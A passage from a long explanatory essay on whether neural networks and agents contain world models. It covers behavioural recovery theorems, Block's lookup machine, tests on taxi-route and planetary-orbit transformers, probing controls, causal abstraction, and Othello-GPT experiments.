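Suppose the robot can drive at the sill slowly or quickly, with the same chance of getting over. If its only goal is to be in the hall one step later, either choice is optimal, whether the chance is 1% or 99%. At most, we could learn from its choices which action is better, not how likely either is to succeed. The ten-attempt goals are more informative because the robot has to compare the probability with a series of thresholds we set.

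### Extensions to less favourable conditions

Two extensions from 2026 relax the assumption that the agent always knows which state it is in. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) also allows the agent to choose at random, provided δ is below one half. Without this limit, a robot could choose its first turn by tossing a fair coin and always have at least half the best possible chance of success, while its behaviour revealed nothing about the sill.

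Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for an agent that doesn't choose at random. We could ask the robot to choose between getting over the sill once and failing several times in a row. One success has a probability of 0.3, three failures in a row 0.34, and four 0.24. A perfect robot will therefore choose three failures over one success, but one success over four failures. We can infer from these two choices alone that the true probability of success is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

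Oddly, the extension to partly observed environments would let us recover the probability even if the robot's sensors gave the same reading everywhere, because the robot would still have to make the right first turn to count as competent. After that turn, it could do no better than move at random until it happened to complete the attempts. This can work because the goals refer to the real state of the house, so the robot can achieve one without realising it. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, a perfect agent wouldn't need to know how the underlying environment works.

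In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav recover only a model of how the agent's observations follow one another. They assume the environment can be reset, so that an outsider can recreate the same situation and query the agent again.

### A model that only the outsider has

A recoverable model is a description of the environment that an outsider can compute from a system's behaviour. The theorem shows that a competent agent's policy, the complete rule that assigns an action to every goal and history, determines such a model. But the agent may have no internal state that functions as this model. The procedure uses only the agent's choices, so any two systems with the same policy yield the same model, whatever is inside them.

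Suppose one robot stores the number 0.3 and uses it to calculate which result is more likely. Another robot has a list of ten first turns, one for each value of r from 0 to 9. The list says "right" for 0, 1 and 2, and "left" for the rest. Both robots switch from right to left at r = 3, so we infer the same probability from their behaviour. But only the first robot stores a number that could represent how hard the sill is to cross. We get 0.3 from the second robot by finding where its turns switch and dividing that value of r by ten.

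Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. They also argue that a neural network's activations must encode the model, since the network's policy depends on its activations. This second claim is less secure if it means that a particular activation stands for the probability. We had to ask several questions to find the switch, and the network could compute each answer in a different way. Its weights would then dispose it to answer correctly, but Ramsey would reply that having a disposition is not the same as representing something.

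### Block's machine

In 1981, the American philosopher Ned Block argued that behaviour alone can't settle whether a system is intelligent, because that depends partly on how the system produces its behaviour. He imagined programmers writing down every sensible typed conversation that could take place within a set time, such as an hour, and storing them all in a machine. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with the whole exchange so far and prints the next line. It could talk sensibly about anything for an hour, but Block thought it would be no more intelligent than a toaster, and that any intelligence in its replies would be the programmers'.

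The same argument applies to world models. A machine could do nothing but look up the best action in a table covering every history and every goal up to some depth. It would still satisfy the theorem's conditions perfectly, and we could recover an accurate model of the house from it.

Defenders of the intentional stance have a strong reply, which starts with the size of the table. By Cifuentes's formula, an environment with only 20 states and 5 actions has roughly 2⁴²⁰⁰ goals that offer two sequences of up to 21 steps. That is about 10¹²⁶⁴ goals, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. We will never meet a machine with a row for each goal, so any real system that is competent at every one of them must work in some more compact way.

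They can add that if such a table did exist, attributing beliefs to the machine would still be useful. Nobody could predict what the machine will do by reading through the table, but we could make good predictions by assuming that the machine knows the sill is hard to cross. Attributing beliefs to a lectern, by contrast, tells us nothing we didn't already know. It also doesn't matter that the programmers supplied the answers, because evolution and other people supplied many of our own abilities, and we still count those abilities as ours. If we found out that our neighbour's brain worked by looking things up in an enormous table, we might be astonished, but we would probably still say that she knows the way home.

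Finally, the defender can point out that the table covers only conversations up to a certain length. Someone who can talk sensibly for an hour can usually continue for another minute, and we would expect the same of Block's machine, but it has nothing stored for that minute. A long enough test would therefore distinguish it from a person.

The argument from size is convincing, but it treats behaviour as evidence of something inside the machine. If broad competence impresses us because only a compact process could produce it, then it matters what that process is, and many compact processes are not models of the world. A system could have a collection of rough rules, each of which works for only some goals. The argument also doesn't apply to the robot with ten stored turns, which would be easy to build. The defender can answer that ten questions about one sill are too few to justify attributing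 a belief, and that the robot has no answer if we ask about eleven attempts.

The only remaining case is an imaginary lookup table with an entry for every situation. A defender of Dennett would say that a machine using this table knows its way around, and Block would disagree. No behavioural experiment could settle this, because Block's example assumes that the machine behaves the same as one that does know its way around.

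### Do different routes to the same place count as the same?

To detect a system that relies on a collection of rough rules, researchers can do more than check whether its next step is legal. A system can pass that check with no world model at all. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, without looking at the board, makes an illegal move only if that column is full. If the columns are a thousand discs high, the program makes a legal move on more than 99% of boards.

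Vafa and colleagues propose two better tests, based on a classic theorem about machines with a finite number of states. The first, compression, is that if two histories lead to the same state, exactly the same continuations should be possible after both. The second, distinction, is that if two histories lead to different states, some continuation should be possible after only one of them. That continuation may be many steps long, so checking one step at a time can miss the difference.

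They applied these tests to routes based on taxi rides in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next direction from a starting point, a destination and the turns so far. Some transformers learned from the shortest paths between two points, some from shortest paths on maps with altered street lengths, and some from random walks.

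The networks were very good at finding routes. The network trained on shortest paths generated the shortest possible route 97% of the time, although none of the pairs of endpoints had appeared in its training. A probe could also usually identify the taxi's current intersection from a network's activations.

To test compression, Vafa and colleagues chose pairs of routes that reached the same intersection on the way to the same destination, and checked whether the network accepted the same continuations after both. A continuation counted as accepted if the network gave every turn in it a probability above 1%. For distinction, the table gives recall. Some continuations are valid from one of two states but not the other, and recall is the share of these that the network also accepted from only that state.

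| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest paths, altered lengths | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The low distinction scores are not an entirely fair measure of the networks trained on shortest paths. The test treats every legal route as possible, but training on shortest paths favours giving roundabout routes a very low probability. This explains the poor compression scores less well, because the best way from an intersection to a destination doesn't depend on how the taxi got to the intersection.

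Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. For the network trained on random walks, they had to add streets that pointed in impossible directions or passed over other streets. Occasional errors don't explain this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to routes from the real map, the resulting drawing looked much more like Manhattan.

These failures had practical consequences. In one experiment, the researchers sometimes replaced a network's turn with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability. The network trained on shortest paths completed 99% of its routes without these detours, 66% with 1% of its turns replaced, and only 6% with 10% replaced. The network trained on random walks still completed about half its routes with 75% of its turns replaced, although its compression score was only 50%. So a network can handle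 detours well without having a fully consistent map.

They found a similar gap in GPT-4, a language model from 2023. It solved all their puzzles about where three people were sitting when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it treated the two sets alike only 21% of the time.

### What carries over to a new task

Each new task in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* comes with only a few examples, so the tasks test a network's inductive bias, its tendency to generalise from limited data in one way rather than another. A person who understands where the planets are and how they move should need little help to work out the forces on them.

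Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the planets' positions almost perfectly, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation. They then retrained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet in our solar system, giving it 1% of the correct forces as examples, but it predicted the rest poorly.

The researchers next retrained the model on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and planet and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One depended only on the cosine of a cosine involving a single mass. When the researchers gave a comparison model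 the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found the correct law every time.

This is good evidence that the network didn't apply one law of gravity to the new task, but it may still have had a model of something simpler. Johannes Kepler predicted the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits, without a theory of force, and the network's original task required no more than that. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so the network could learn little about the mass from a list of positions. But the force depends on the mass, which the comparison model had as an input. The network's lack of this information may explain some of its errors in the strength of the force, but not why it failed to learn a consistent dependence on distance.

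The result may also reflect this network more than learning from prediction in general. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* cites earlier work in which a different kind of network, with Newton's laws of motion built in, did recover the law of gravity from orbits. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the transformer failed, which the original experiment did not explain.

A second experiment used Othello, where different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. The researchers gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, and retrained networks on a small number of labelled games. A network that relied on the position should give the same label to any two games that reached the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer that had already learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70. An identical transformer with no such training scored 0.71, so learning the game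 hadn't helped. The transformer that had learned Othello was also worse at separating different positions, scoring 0.62 against 0.84.

One reason may be that some differences between boards don't matter for predicting the next move. When the researchers retrained a network to reconstruct the whole board, its incorrect boards often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the correct ones. The network seemed to have learned enough about the board to tell which moves were legal, but not always where every piece was. Such networks may still have an internal state for the position, since a network could use one when predicting moves but fail to use it when learning an unrelated set of labels.

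### What behaviour leaves undecided

Poor results on these tests can rule out the idea that a single accurate model controls everything a system does. The network trained on shortest paths can't be choosing all its turns from a correct map of Manhattan, because it treats most pairs of routes to the same place differently. But we can't tell from its behaviour whether it has no map, a bad one, or a good one that it uses only some of the time. The last possibility is worth taking seriously because the probe could read off the intersection.

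Competent behaviour can rule out particular alternatives to a world model. If the vacuum cleaner handles questions about eleven attempts at the sill, it isn't relying on a list that stops at ten. If it also adjusts when we put it down in an unexpected place, it isn't replaying a fixed route. As the range of tasks grows, the remaining explanations that don't involve a model become more complicated and less plausible. For most practical purposes, that may be enough evidence.

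Two robots could pass every test we have time to run, even if one uses a stored probability in all its calculations and the other uses a separate rule for each kind of question. We would have to look inside them to find out which one has a state that stands for the sill.

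## What tests would show that a network contains a model of the world and uses it?

Looking inside a network for a world model helps only if we have decided what would count as finding one. Li and colleagues propose a definition testable by experiment, which requires that a simple function be able to compute a simplified state of the world from the network's activations.

### The definition

For the robot vacuum cleaner, the world W is the living room in all its detail. The camera turns the room into a picture (the step α). The early layers of the network, f₁, turn the picture into activations, and the later layers, f₂, turn the activations into motor commands. The simplified state, M, is the robot's place on a floor plan.

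We can find the robot's place in two ways. We can measure it in the room, which amounts to applying a function φ to the world. Or we can let the camera and the early layers do their work, then apply a function g to the activations. The activations contain a world model if both ways give the same answer for every state w of the room:

φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

Suppose the robot is 2 m from the window, and two of its activations are 0.5 and 3. If g adds the first activation to half the second, it gives 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. The same g also has to give the right distance when the robot is somewhere else.

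Both φ and g have to be simple. If any function would do, a researcher could pick an arbitrary calculation on the activations and call whatever it produced M. A complicated g might also contain a program for working out positions from pictures, and we would then learn little about the network from its success. Researchers usually restrict g to weighted sums. Restricting φ is harder, because nobody has a mathematical description of a living room. Li and colleagues suggest using functions that a person can understand, and they admit that this is vague.

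Real networks satisfy the equation only approximately. Li and colleagues treat a rough fit as evidence of a model that explains part of the network's behavior, while rules of thumb may explain the rest. The equation may also hold only in some situations, in which case they call the model a local world model. They speculate that this is the most we can hope to find in a general-purpose system.

### Learned and emergent models

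A network can satisfy the equation for uninteresting reasons, so Li and colleagues add further conditions. They call a world model "learned" if no equally simple function can read M directly from the input. Otherwise the early layers may have only passed the input on.

For example, suppose a network receives the position of a pendulum every tenth of a second, and a probe finds the pendulum's speed in the activations. If the last two positions were 4.0 and 4.6 cm, the speed was about (4.6 − 4.0) / 0.1 = 6 cm per second. That speed is already a weighted sum of two inputs. Li and colleagues cite a theorem by Floris Takens which shows that the problem is widespread. If n numbers describe a system's full state, 2n + 1 successive readings of one quantity usually contain enough information to reconstruct the full state.

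Text raises the same problem. Suppose the word "snow" appears near 30 of every thousand mentions of Oslo, 12 of Rome and none of Cairo. Adding 30 to each count gives 60, 42 and 30, roughly the cities' latitudes. Real counts are messier, but Li and colleagues report that simple summaries of which words occur together already contain a rough model of many things, from social structures to geography. A network that received these counts as input would have a crude map before it calculated anything. A language model receives words rather than counts, so it is less clear how the condition applies. Other researchers have found the locations of places in language models' activations, but Li and colleagues say it would take more work to show that these maps are learned.

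They call a world model emergent if no equally simple function can read M from the output. If engineers train a network to report the robot's position, it would be no surprise to find the position in the layer just before the report. (Other researchers use "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly during training, which is a different idea.)

We can use these two conditions to judge whether a discovery is interesting, but not whether a state represents anything. For example, an engineer could feed the robot's coordinates straight into the network. The state that stored them wouldn't be a learned model, but the robot might still use it to plan every route.

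### Causal models

The later layers may ignore a model that the activations contain. For example, half of the units in a layer might carry the robot's position while the next layer reads only the other half. Li and colleagues call a world model causally complete if M determines the network's entire output, which means that some function φ₂ satisfies

f₂(z) = φ₂(g(z))

for any activations z. They expect to find complete models only in networks trained on small artificial tasks. For other networks they use a weaker condition. Let h pick out one aspect of the output, such as whether the robot turns left or right. The model is causal if M predicts this aspect:

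h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z))

The aspect has to vary, or a robot that always drove forwards would pass. It also makes sense to check the equation on activations that the network wouldn't normally produce. In ordinary operation, M might predict the turn only because both depend on the same camera picture. If a researcher changes the activations so that g gives a different position, and the robot then turns as it would at that position, the shared picture can't explain the match. Some networks store the same information in several layers, so the researcher may have to change it in all of them.

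Li and colleagues' main example is Alec Radford's sentiment neuron, the unit that made a network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. The world contains the reviewers and their feelings, α is the writing and collecting of reviews, and M is the writer's sentiment. The function g reads only this unit's activation. M predicts one aspect of the network's output, the tone of the text. Li and colleagues mention a later paper that questioned the unit's role in prediction, but they find its results unclear.

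The example also shows that what we can conclude about the unit depends heavily on the choice of φ. Human labellers judged sentiment by reading the reviews, so they had no more access to the writers' feelings than the network did. If a company pays someone to praise a kettle she hates, the labellers will mark the review as positive, and the unit's activation will match their label. The experiments therefore support the claim that the unit tracks the tone of a review, but they are weaker evidence that it tracks the reviewer's state of mind.

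### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe is an attempt to find g. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes training a probe as a way to estimate the mutual information between a network's activations and some property. But information alone can't be what makes a layer interesting, because calculation never adds information about the world that the input lacked:

I(activations; M) ≤ I(input; M)

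The camera picture contains at least as much information about the robot's position as any later layer does, so a good probe result is interesting only if the network has put that information into a form that is easier to read.

The probe itself may also have learned to do the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the activations preserve everything in the input, a powerful enough probe can learn any task from them, given enough examples. This happens in practice. *Mechanistic?* (2024) reports that many early probing methods seemed to extract more information from random lists of numbers than from those produced by trained networks.

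Hewitt and Liang's remedy is to give the probe a second task that it can learn only by memorising. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, with 45 labels. For the control task, they gave each word a random label, unrelated to grammar, and kept it the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always have label 17. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

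| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes perform almost equally well on the real labels. But the network with 1,000 hidden units can memorise random labels nearly as well as it can identify parts of speech, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. When the task was to find which word each word depends on grammatically, a probe of this kind scored 92.3% on the real answers and 93.0% on the random ones.

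Measuring selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent a property best. Weighted sums were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to tell which word the model is reading.

This possibility also weakens the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new probing method that scored 74% on random labels, only 20 points less than on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another experiment in the paper had suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether success on random labels is due to the probe alone, since activations that make each word easy to identify would also contribute.

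A better control depends on which shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will help when copied into another run. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among states from the same position, which preserves the link between position and label but removes any other pattern. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

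*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that high selectivity indicates that a state "genuinely encodes" a property. This is reasonable if "encodes" means that the state contains the information in a convenient form. In Baker and colleagues' terms, high selectivity is evidence that the information is in a usable format, but not that the network uses it.

### Causal abstraction

Changing one state and watching the output can show that the state affects the output. Researchers often want to know more, such as whether the states work together to carry out some simple procedure. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use a task from animal psychology to explain how to test this.

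An animal sees two pairs of pictures and has to answer "yes" if the pictures match in both pairs or in neither. A natural procedure is to work out whether the first pair match (B₁), do the same for the second pair (B₂), then answer "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are equal. Each of these three steps is an XNOR operation, which gives 1 if its two inputs are the same and 0 if they differ.

Geiger and colleagues describe a small neural network that gives the same answers. It has four inputs, x₁ to x₄, each 0 or 1. The four units in its first hidden layer calculate

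max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁), max(0, x₃ − x₄), max(0, x₄ − x₃)

If the first pair match, the first two units are both 0. If they differ, one of these units is 1. The last two units do the same for the second pair. Let p be the sum of the first two units and q the sum of the last two. The second hidden layer calculates

max(0, p − q), max(0, q − p), p, q

The output unit multiplies these four numbers by 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with 0. An output of 0 means "yes", and anything above 0 means "no".

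The hypothesis is that the last two units of the first hidden layer play the role of B₂, with equal activations meaning "match". To test this, we run the network on (1, 0, 0, 0), where the first pair differ and the second pair match. We then run it on (0, 0, 1, 0), where the second pair differ, and copy the activations of those two units into the first run, which is called patching.

| Run | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Output | Answer |
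|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | No |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | No |
| (1, 0, 0, 0), patched | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | Yes |

The procedure predicts this change. B₁ is 0 in the first run because the first pair differ. Patching changes B₂ from 1 to 0, so B₁ and B₂ are now equal and the answer should be "yes". The patch can't simply have carried over the answer from the second run, because that answer was "no". (The minus signs matter here. With weights of +0.99, the patched output would be 1.98 and the answer would stay "no".)

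The later layers depend only on p and q, so the prediction is also right for all 256 ways of patching these two units from one of the 16 inputs into another. The procedure is a causal abstraction of the network if this kind of agreement holds for every intervention in a chosen set. In symbols, if τ translates the network's states into the procedure's and ω translates the interventions, then for each intervention i

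τ(run of the network under i) = run of the procedure under ω(i)

Networks that learn the task by training tend to spread each variable over many units. In one such network, researchers couldn't match the procedure's variables to separate groups of units. But they found a match after rotating the space of activations, which replaces individual units with weighted sums of units.

Suppose a variable is stored as the sum of two activations, a + b. To patch it without changing the difference, a − b, we calculate both quantities, replace the sum and convert back to activations. If a and b are 3 and 1, their sum is 4 and their difference is 2. If the sum in the other run is 8, the patched activations are 5 and 3, which add up to 8 and still differ by 2. Researchers can train a program to find the weighted sums that work best. They then measure interchange intervention accuracy, which is how often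 the patched network gives the answer that the procedure predicts.

### The triviality objection

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if these translations can be any reversible function, rather than just weighted sums, then almost any network that solves a task implements every procedure that solves the same task.

The proof's main assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input, that suitable activations in each layer could produce any output, and that the network is large enough to fit the procedure. Roughly, the activations then identify the input uniquely, so an unrestricted translation can recover the input, calculate any variable the procedure needs, and find activations that lead to the required output. Arbitrarily matching six states to six doors was similarly easy because we built the correspondence ourselves,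 but here the correspondence also survives interventions.

Sutter and colleagues also tested language models of various sizes on sentences such as "Ana and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to", where the next word should be "Ana". They looked for a procedure that records the order of the names and then uses it to choose one. With a flexible enough translation, they got perfect interchange intervention accuracy even from models whose weights were still random. A random model can't do the task, so the perfect accuracy must have come from the translation.

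Geiger and colleagues give a small example of what can go wrong. One part of a circuit, D₁, checks whether the first pair match, and another part, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The output copies D₂, and nothing reads D₁. No part of the circuit checks the second pair separately. Yet if we define B₂ as "D₁ and D₂ are equal", B₂ is always 1 when the second pair match and 0 when they don't. We can also imitate interventions. To make the circuit act as if the first pair matched, we set D₁ to 1 and rewire D₂ so that it computes only whether the second pair match. By the unrestricted definition, the circuit implements the three-step procedure, even though we had to build the separate check on the second pair ourselves.

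Restricting translations to weighted sums would block the proof. In the language model experiments, the accuracy of weighted sums followed the model's own ability much more closely, and became nearly perfect only once the model had finished training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but can't justify it formally. Weighted sums sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may also have learned part of the task. Some networks also store information in other forms. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols and encoded each symbol in the direction of the activations and its position in their size.

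### A reply from generalisation and prediction

Geiger and colleagues think causal abstraction is still useful despite the proof, because we can use even a strange translation to control a network through variables we understand. They compare the proof to theorems showing that an agent that behaves well enough must contain a model. They are inclined to accept that such a translation is enough for the network to implement the procedure if all we want to explain is one precisely defined behaviour.

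We usually want an explanation of a network to predict what it will do with new inputs, not only the ones used to find the translation. For comparison, suppose a child does well on the matching task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by the three-step procedure. We then expect her to succeed with arrows that point up or down, provided she can tell them apart. If she fails, we should conclude that she never had a general ability to judge sameness.

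Strange translations seem to fail this test. Sutter and colleagues trained a translation on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with different names. Weighted sums have done better. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables found with weighted sums helped predict whether a language model would handle new versions of a task, such as judging whether a price falls within a range when the currency changes.

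This is a convincing reason to test translations on new kinds of input, and researchers can do so without first deciding which translations are natural. But it doesn't fully answer the objection. The flexible translations worked on new sentences with familiar names, so the verdict depends on how different the new inputs have to be. Geiger and colleagues also base their restriction on what we want from an explanation. Dennett could accept this, since he thinks a pattern is real if it helps us predict. A realist would say that a translation predicts well because it corresponds to states the network uses, and would treat good predictions as evidence of those states.

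### An experiment on misrepresentation

A network can pass a causal test without showing that its states can be wrong. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, includes error among three requirements for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform its task.
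- Misrepresentation: it is possible for the activations to be wrong about the property.

Harding takes these from widely held philosophical views and doesn't offer them as a strict definition. She includes the third because we want to explain a network's failures as well as its successes. Activations misrepresent an input if they lead the later layers to treat it as having a property it lacks. This usually, but not always, makes the network do worse at its task.

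Harding imagines that BERT, a language model from 2018, wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. To test explanations of this kind, she proposes two interventions, "modify" and "correct".

An experiment could start with 200 grammatical sentences that BERT rejects. Suppose a probe that reads parts of speech from BERT's activations labels a noun as a verb in 80 of them. In those 80 sentences, we change the activations just enough for the probe to read "noun" and check whether BERT now accepts the sentence. We also make the opposite change, from "noun" to "verb", in sentences that BERT judged correctly. If BERT rejects the 80 sentences because it encodes the noun as a verb, correcting the activations should make it accept many of them, and the opposite change should cause new errors. A random change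 of the same size should do neither.

We should also compare this with erasing the information. If we remove the information about part of speech from the activations, BERT may make more mistakes, but we have no reason to expect it to treat nouns as verbs in particular. A misrepresentation should cause a specific mistake. We can create such a mistake in the small network for the matching task by giving it (1, 0, 1, 1), where the second pair match, and setting the last two units of the first hidden layer to 1 and 0. The network then answers "yes", which would be correct if the second pair differed.

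Correcting the network's own errors is stronger evidence than creating new ones. The patch in the small network is the same kind we used to test causal abstraction, and we call the result misrepresentation only because we chose a value that doesn't fit the input. BERT was in the wrong state before anyone intervened, and that state explains why it failed.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts similar requirements for information and use but rejects the third. It argues that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves, so a test for representation doesn't need to include error. A correct state can still lead to failure if later layers handle it badly, but if correcting one state repairs many related errors, we learn something about both the state's content and its use.

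### Which criteria the tests measure

Each test makes one of the philosophers' criteria measurable, at least in part.

| Test | Criterion |
|---|---|
| A probe predicts a feature of the world from the activations | The state carries information |
| A simple probe succeeds, and does much worse on control tasks | The information is in a usable format |
| Changing the state changes the output | The system uses the state |
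| Patched states have the effects that a procedure predicts | The state has a specific role in a larger process |
| Correcting a wrong state removes an error | The state can misrepresent |

None of these tests directly measures whether a state can stand in for something absent, and the definition of Li and colleagues makes this difficult to test. Its equation starts from what the network currently receives, and if someone covers the robot's camera, a black picture doesn't determine where the robot is. We could count all the earlier pictures and motor commands as part of the input, but the equation still requires M to be correct. If the wheels slip and the robot's estimate is wrong, the error counts against its having a world model, although a stand-in should be able to be wrong in this way. A better test would be to cover the camera, drive the robot around, and check whether the state keeps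 changing with its position and still guides its turns.

Patching also can't show that a system uses the relations among its states. The robot that subtracts door numbers and the robot that looks up its moves in a list both pass the test. If we copy in the number for the second door from another trip, each robot drives as if it had started at that door. To tell them apart, we would have to use a number that never occurs in normal operation. Given 3.5 as its current position, the subtracting robot would drive one and a half doors to reach the fifth door, while the other robot would find no entry for 3.5 in its list.

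A state that directs action is harder to test, because a probe needs examples with known answers. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that researchers can look up the true state of a game board, but usually have no independent record of a system's goals. Ward's criterion suggests that researchers could instead change a state they suspect directs the robot to its dock, and check whether the robot then ends up somewhere else from every starting point, whatever route it has to take.

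The tests also don't fully settle what the internal state represents, because they can't distinguish the board-game network from its twin trained on the chemical plant's log. The researcher supplies the probe's labels, and the claim that M is the state of a board rather than of some valves comes from those labels.

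## What do the criteria say about networks that have been examined from the inside?

The best-known test case is a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it to test whether a network given only sequences learns just their surface patterns or also forms a model of the process that produces them. A board game suits this question because the "world" is just the position on the board, and a short program can compute the true position after any list of moves.

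In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and a player who can't do this misses a turn. The trapped discs change colour. One move can change discs in several directions, and a disc may change colour many times during a game.

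The network, which researchers call Othello-GPT, receives as its only input a list of squares, such as F5, D6, C3. The squares are given as arbitrary labels, which don't indicate that C4 is next to B4. Li and colleagues trained one copy on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games. The copy trained on random games made an illegal move its top prediction 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship copy and 93.29% for an untrained network.

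Memorised games can't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that did not open at C5, one of the four possible first moves. On games it had never seen, only 0.02% of its top predictions were illegal moves.

### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues fitted probes that classify each square as black, white or empty. A probe that always output "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. The table gives the lowest error rate across all layers.

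| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Small network | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

Probes do better than chance even on an untrained network, because it preserves some information about the moves. But the small network used as a probe could recover the full board only from a trained Othello-GPT. This partly answers the worry that the probe had learned the rules and was computing the board itself, since it had the same chance to do so with the untrained network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still raises the worry, because training might also have arranged the list of moves in a way that made this calculation easier.

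The weighted sums did little better than identifying the filled squares correctly and guessing their colours at random, which would give an error rate of about 23.5%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network encodes the board in a complicated form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the labels were the problem. They labelled discs "mine" if they were the colour of the player about to move and "yours" otherwise. Weighted sums then classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 61.8% for always guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game.

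The choice of labels matters because a network could store whose disc is whose in a very simple form, and a researcher using a weighted sum to look for colours would miss it. Let m be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when m and t are equal. Suppose a weighted sum, am + bt + c, were positive for black discs and negative for white ones. For the two black cases, a + b + c and −a − b + c would both be positive, so their total, 2c, would be positive. For the two white cases, a − b + c and −a + b + c would both be negative, so 2c would be negative. No weights can satisfy both conditions.

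*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeats the probing with a stricter baseline, which is how much of the board one can predict without working out any colour changes. It concludes that the claim of a world model is strongest for the "mine" and "yours" labels.

### Changing the board

To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. If eight moves were legal, for example, they took the network's top eight predictions and counted as errors any illegal moves among them and any legal moves missing from them.

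With the activations unchanged, the network's predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors when scored against the altered boards. Changing the activations reduced the average to 0.12. Each wrongly included move displaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and an average of 0.12 means the network made errors on at most 6% of the boards.

A second set of 1,000 cases used altered boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce. The average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. None of these boards could have appeared in the network's training games, so it couldn't have learned the right responses from those games.

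Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a simpler method, adding the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations in each layer. Changing a disc's owner this way left 0.10 errors on average, and erasing a disc left 0.02.

But a network doesn't always use a board that can be read from inside it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that weighted sums can recover the board even from a single-layer version of the network, though only the deeper versions used it to make predictions.

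### Many local rules

A programmer would write the rule for legal moves once, as an instruction to start from an empty square, pass over the opponent's discs and look for one of your own. This would work for every square and direction. Without a general rule, a network needs to recognise each line separately. Eighteen lines of three or more squares start from a corner square, six in each of three directions. I count 960 such lines from the 60 squares on which a player can place a disc.

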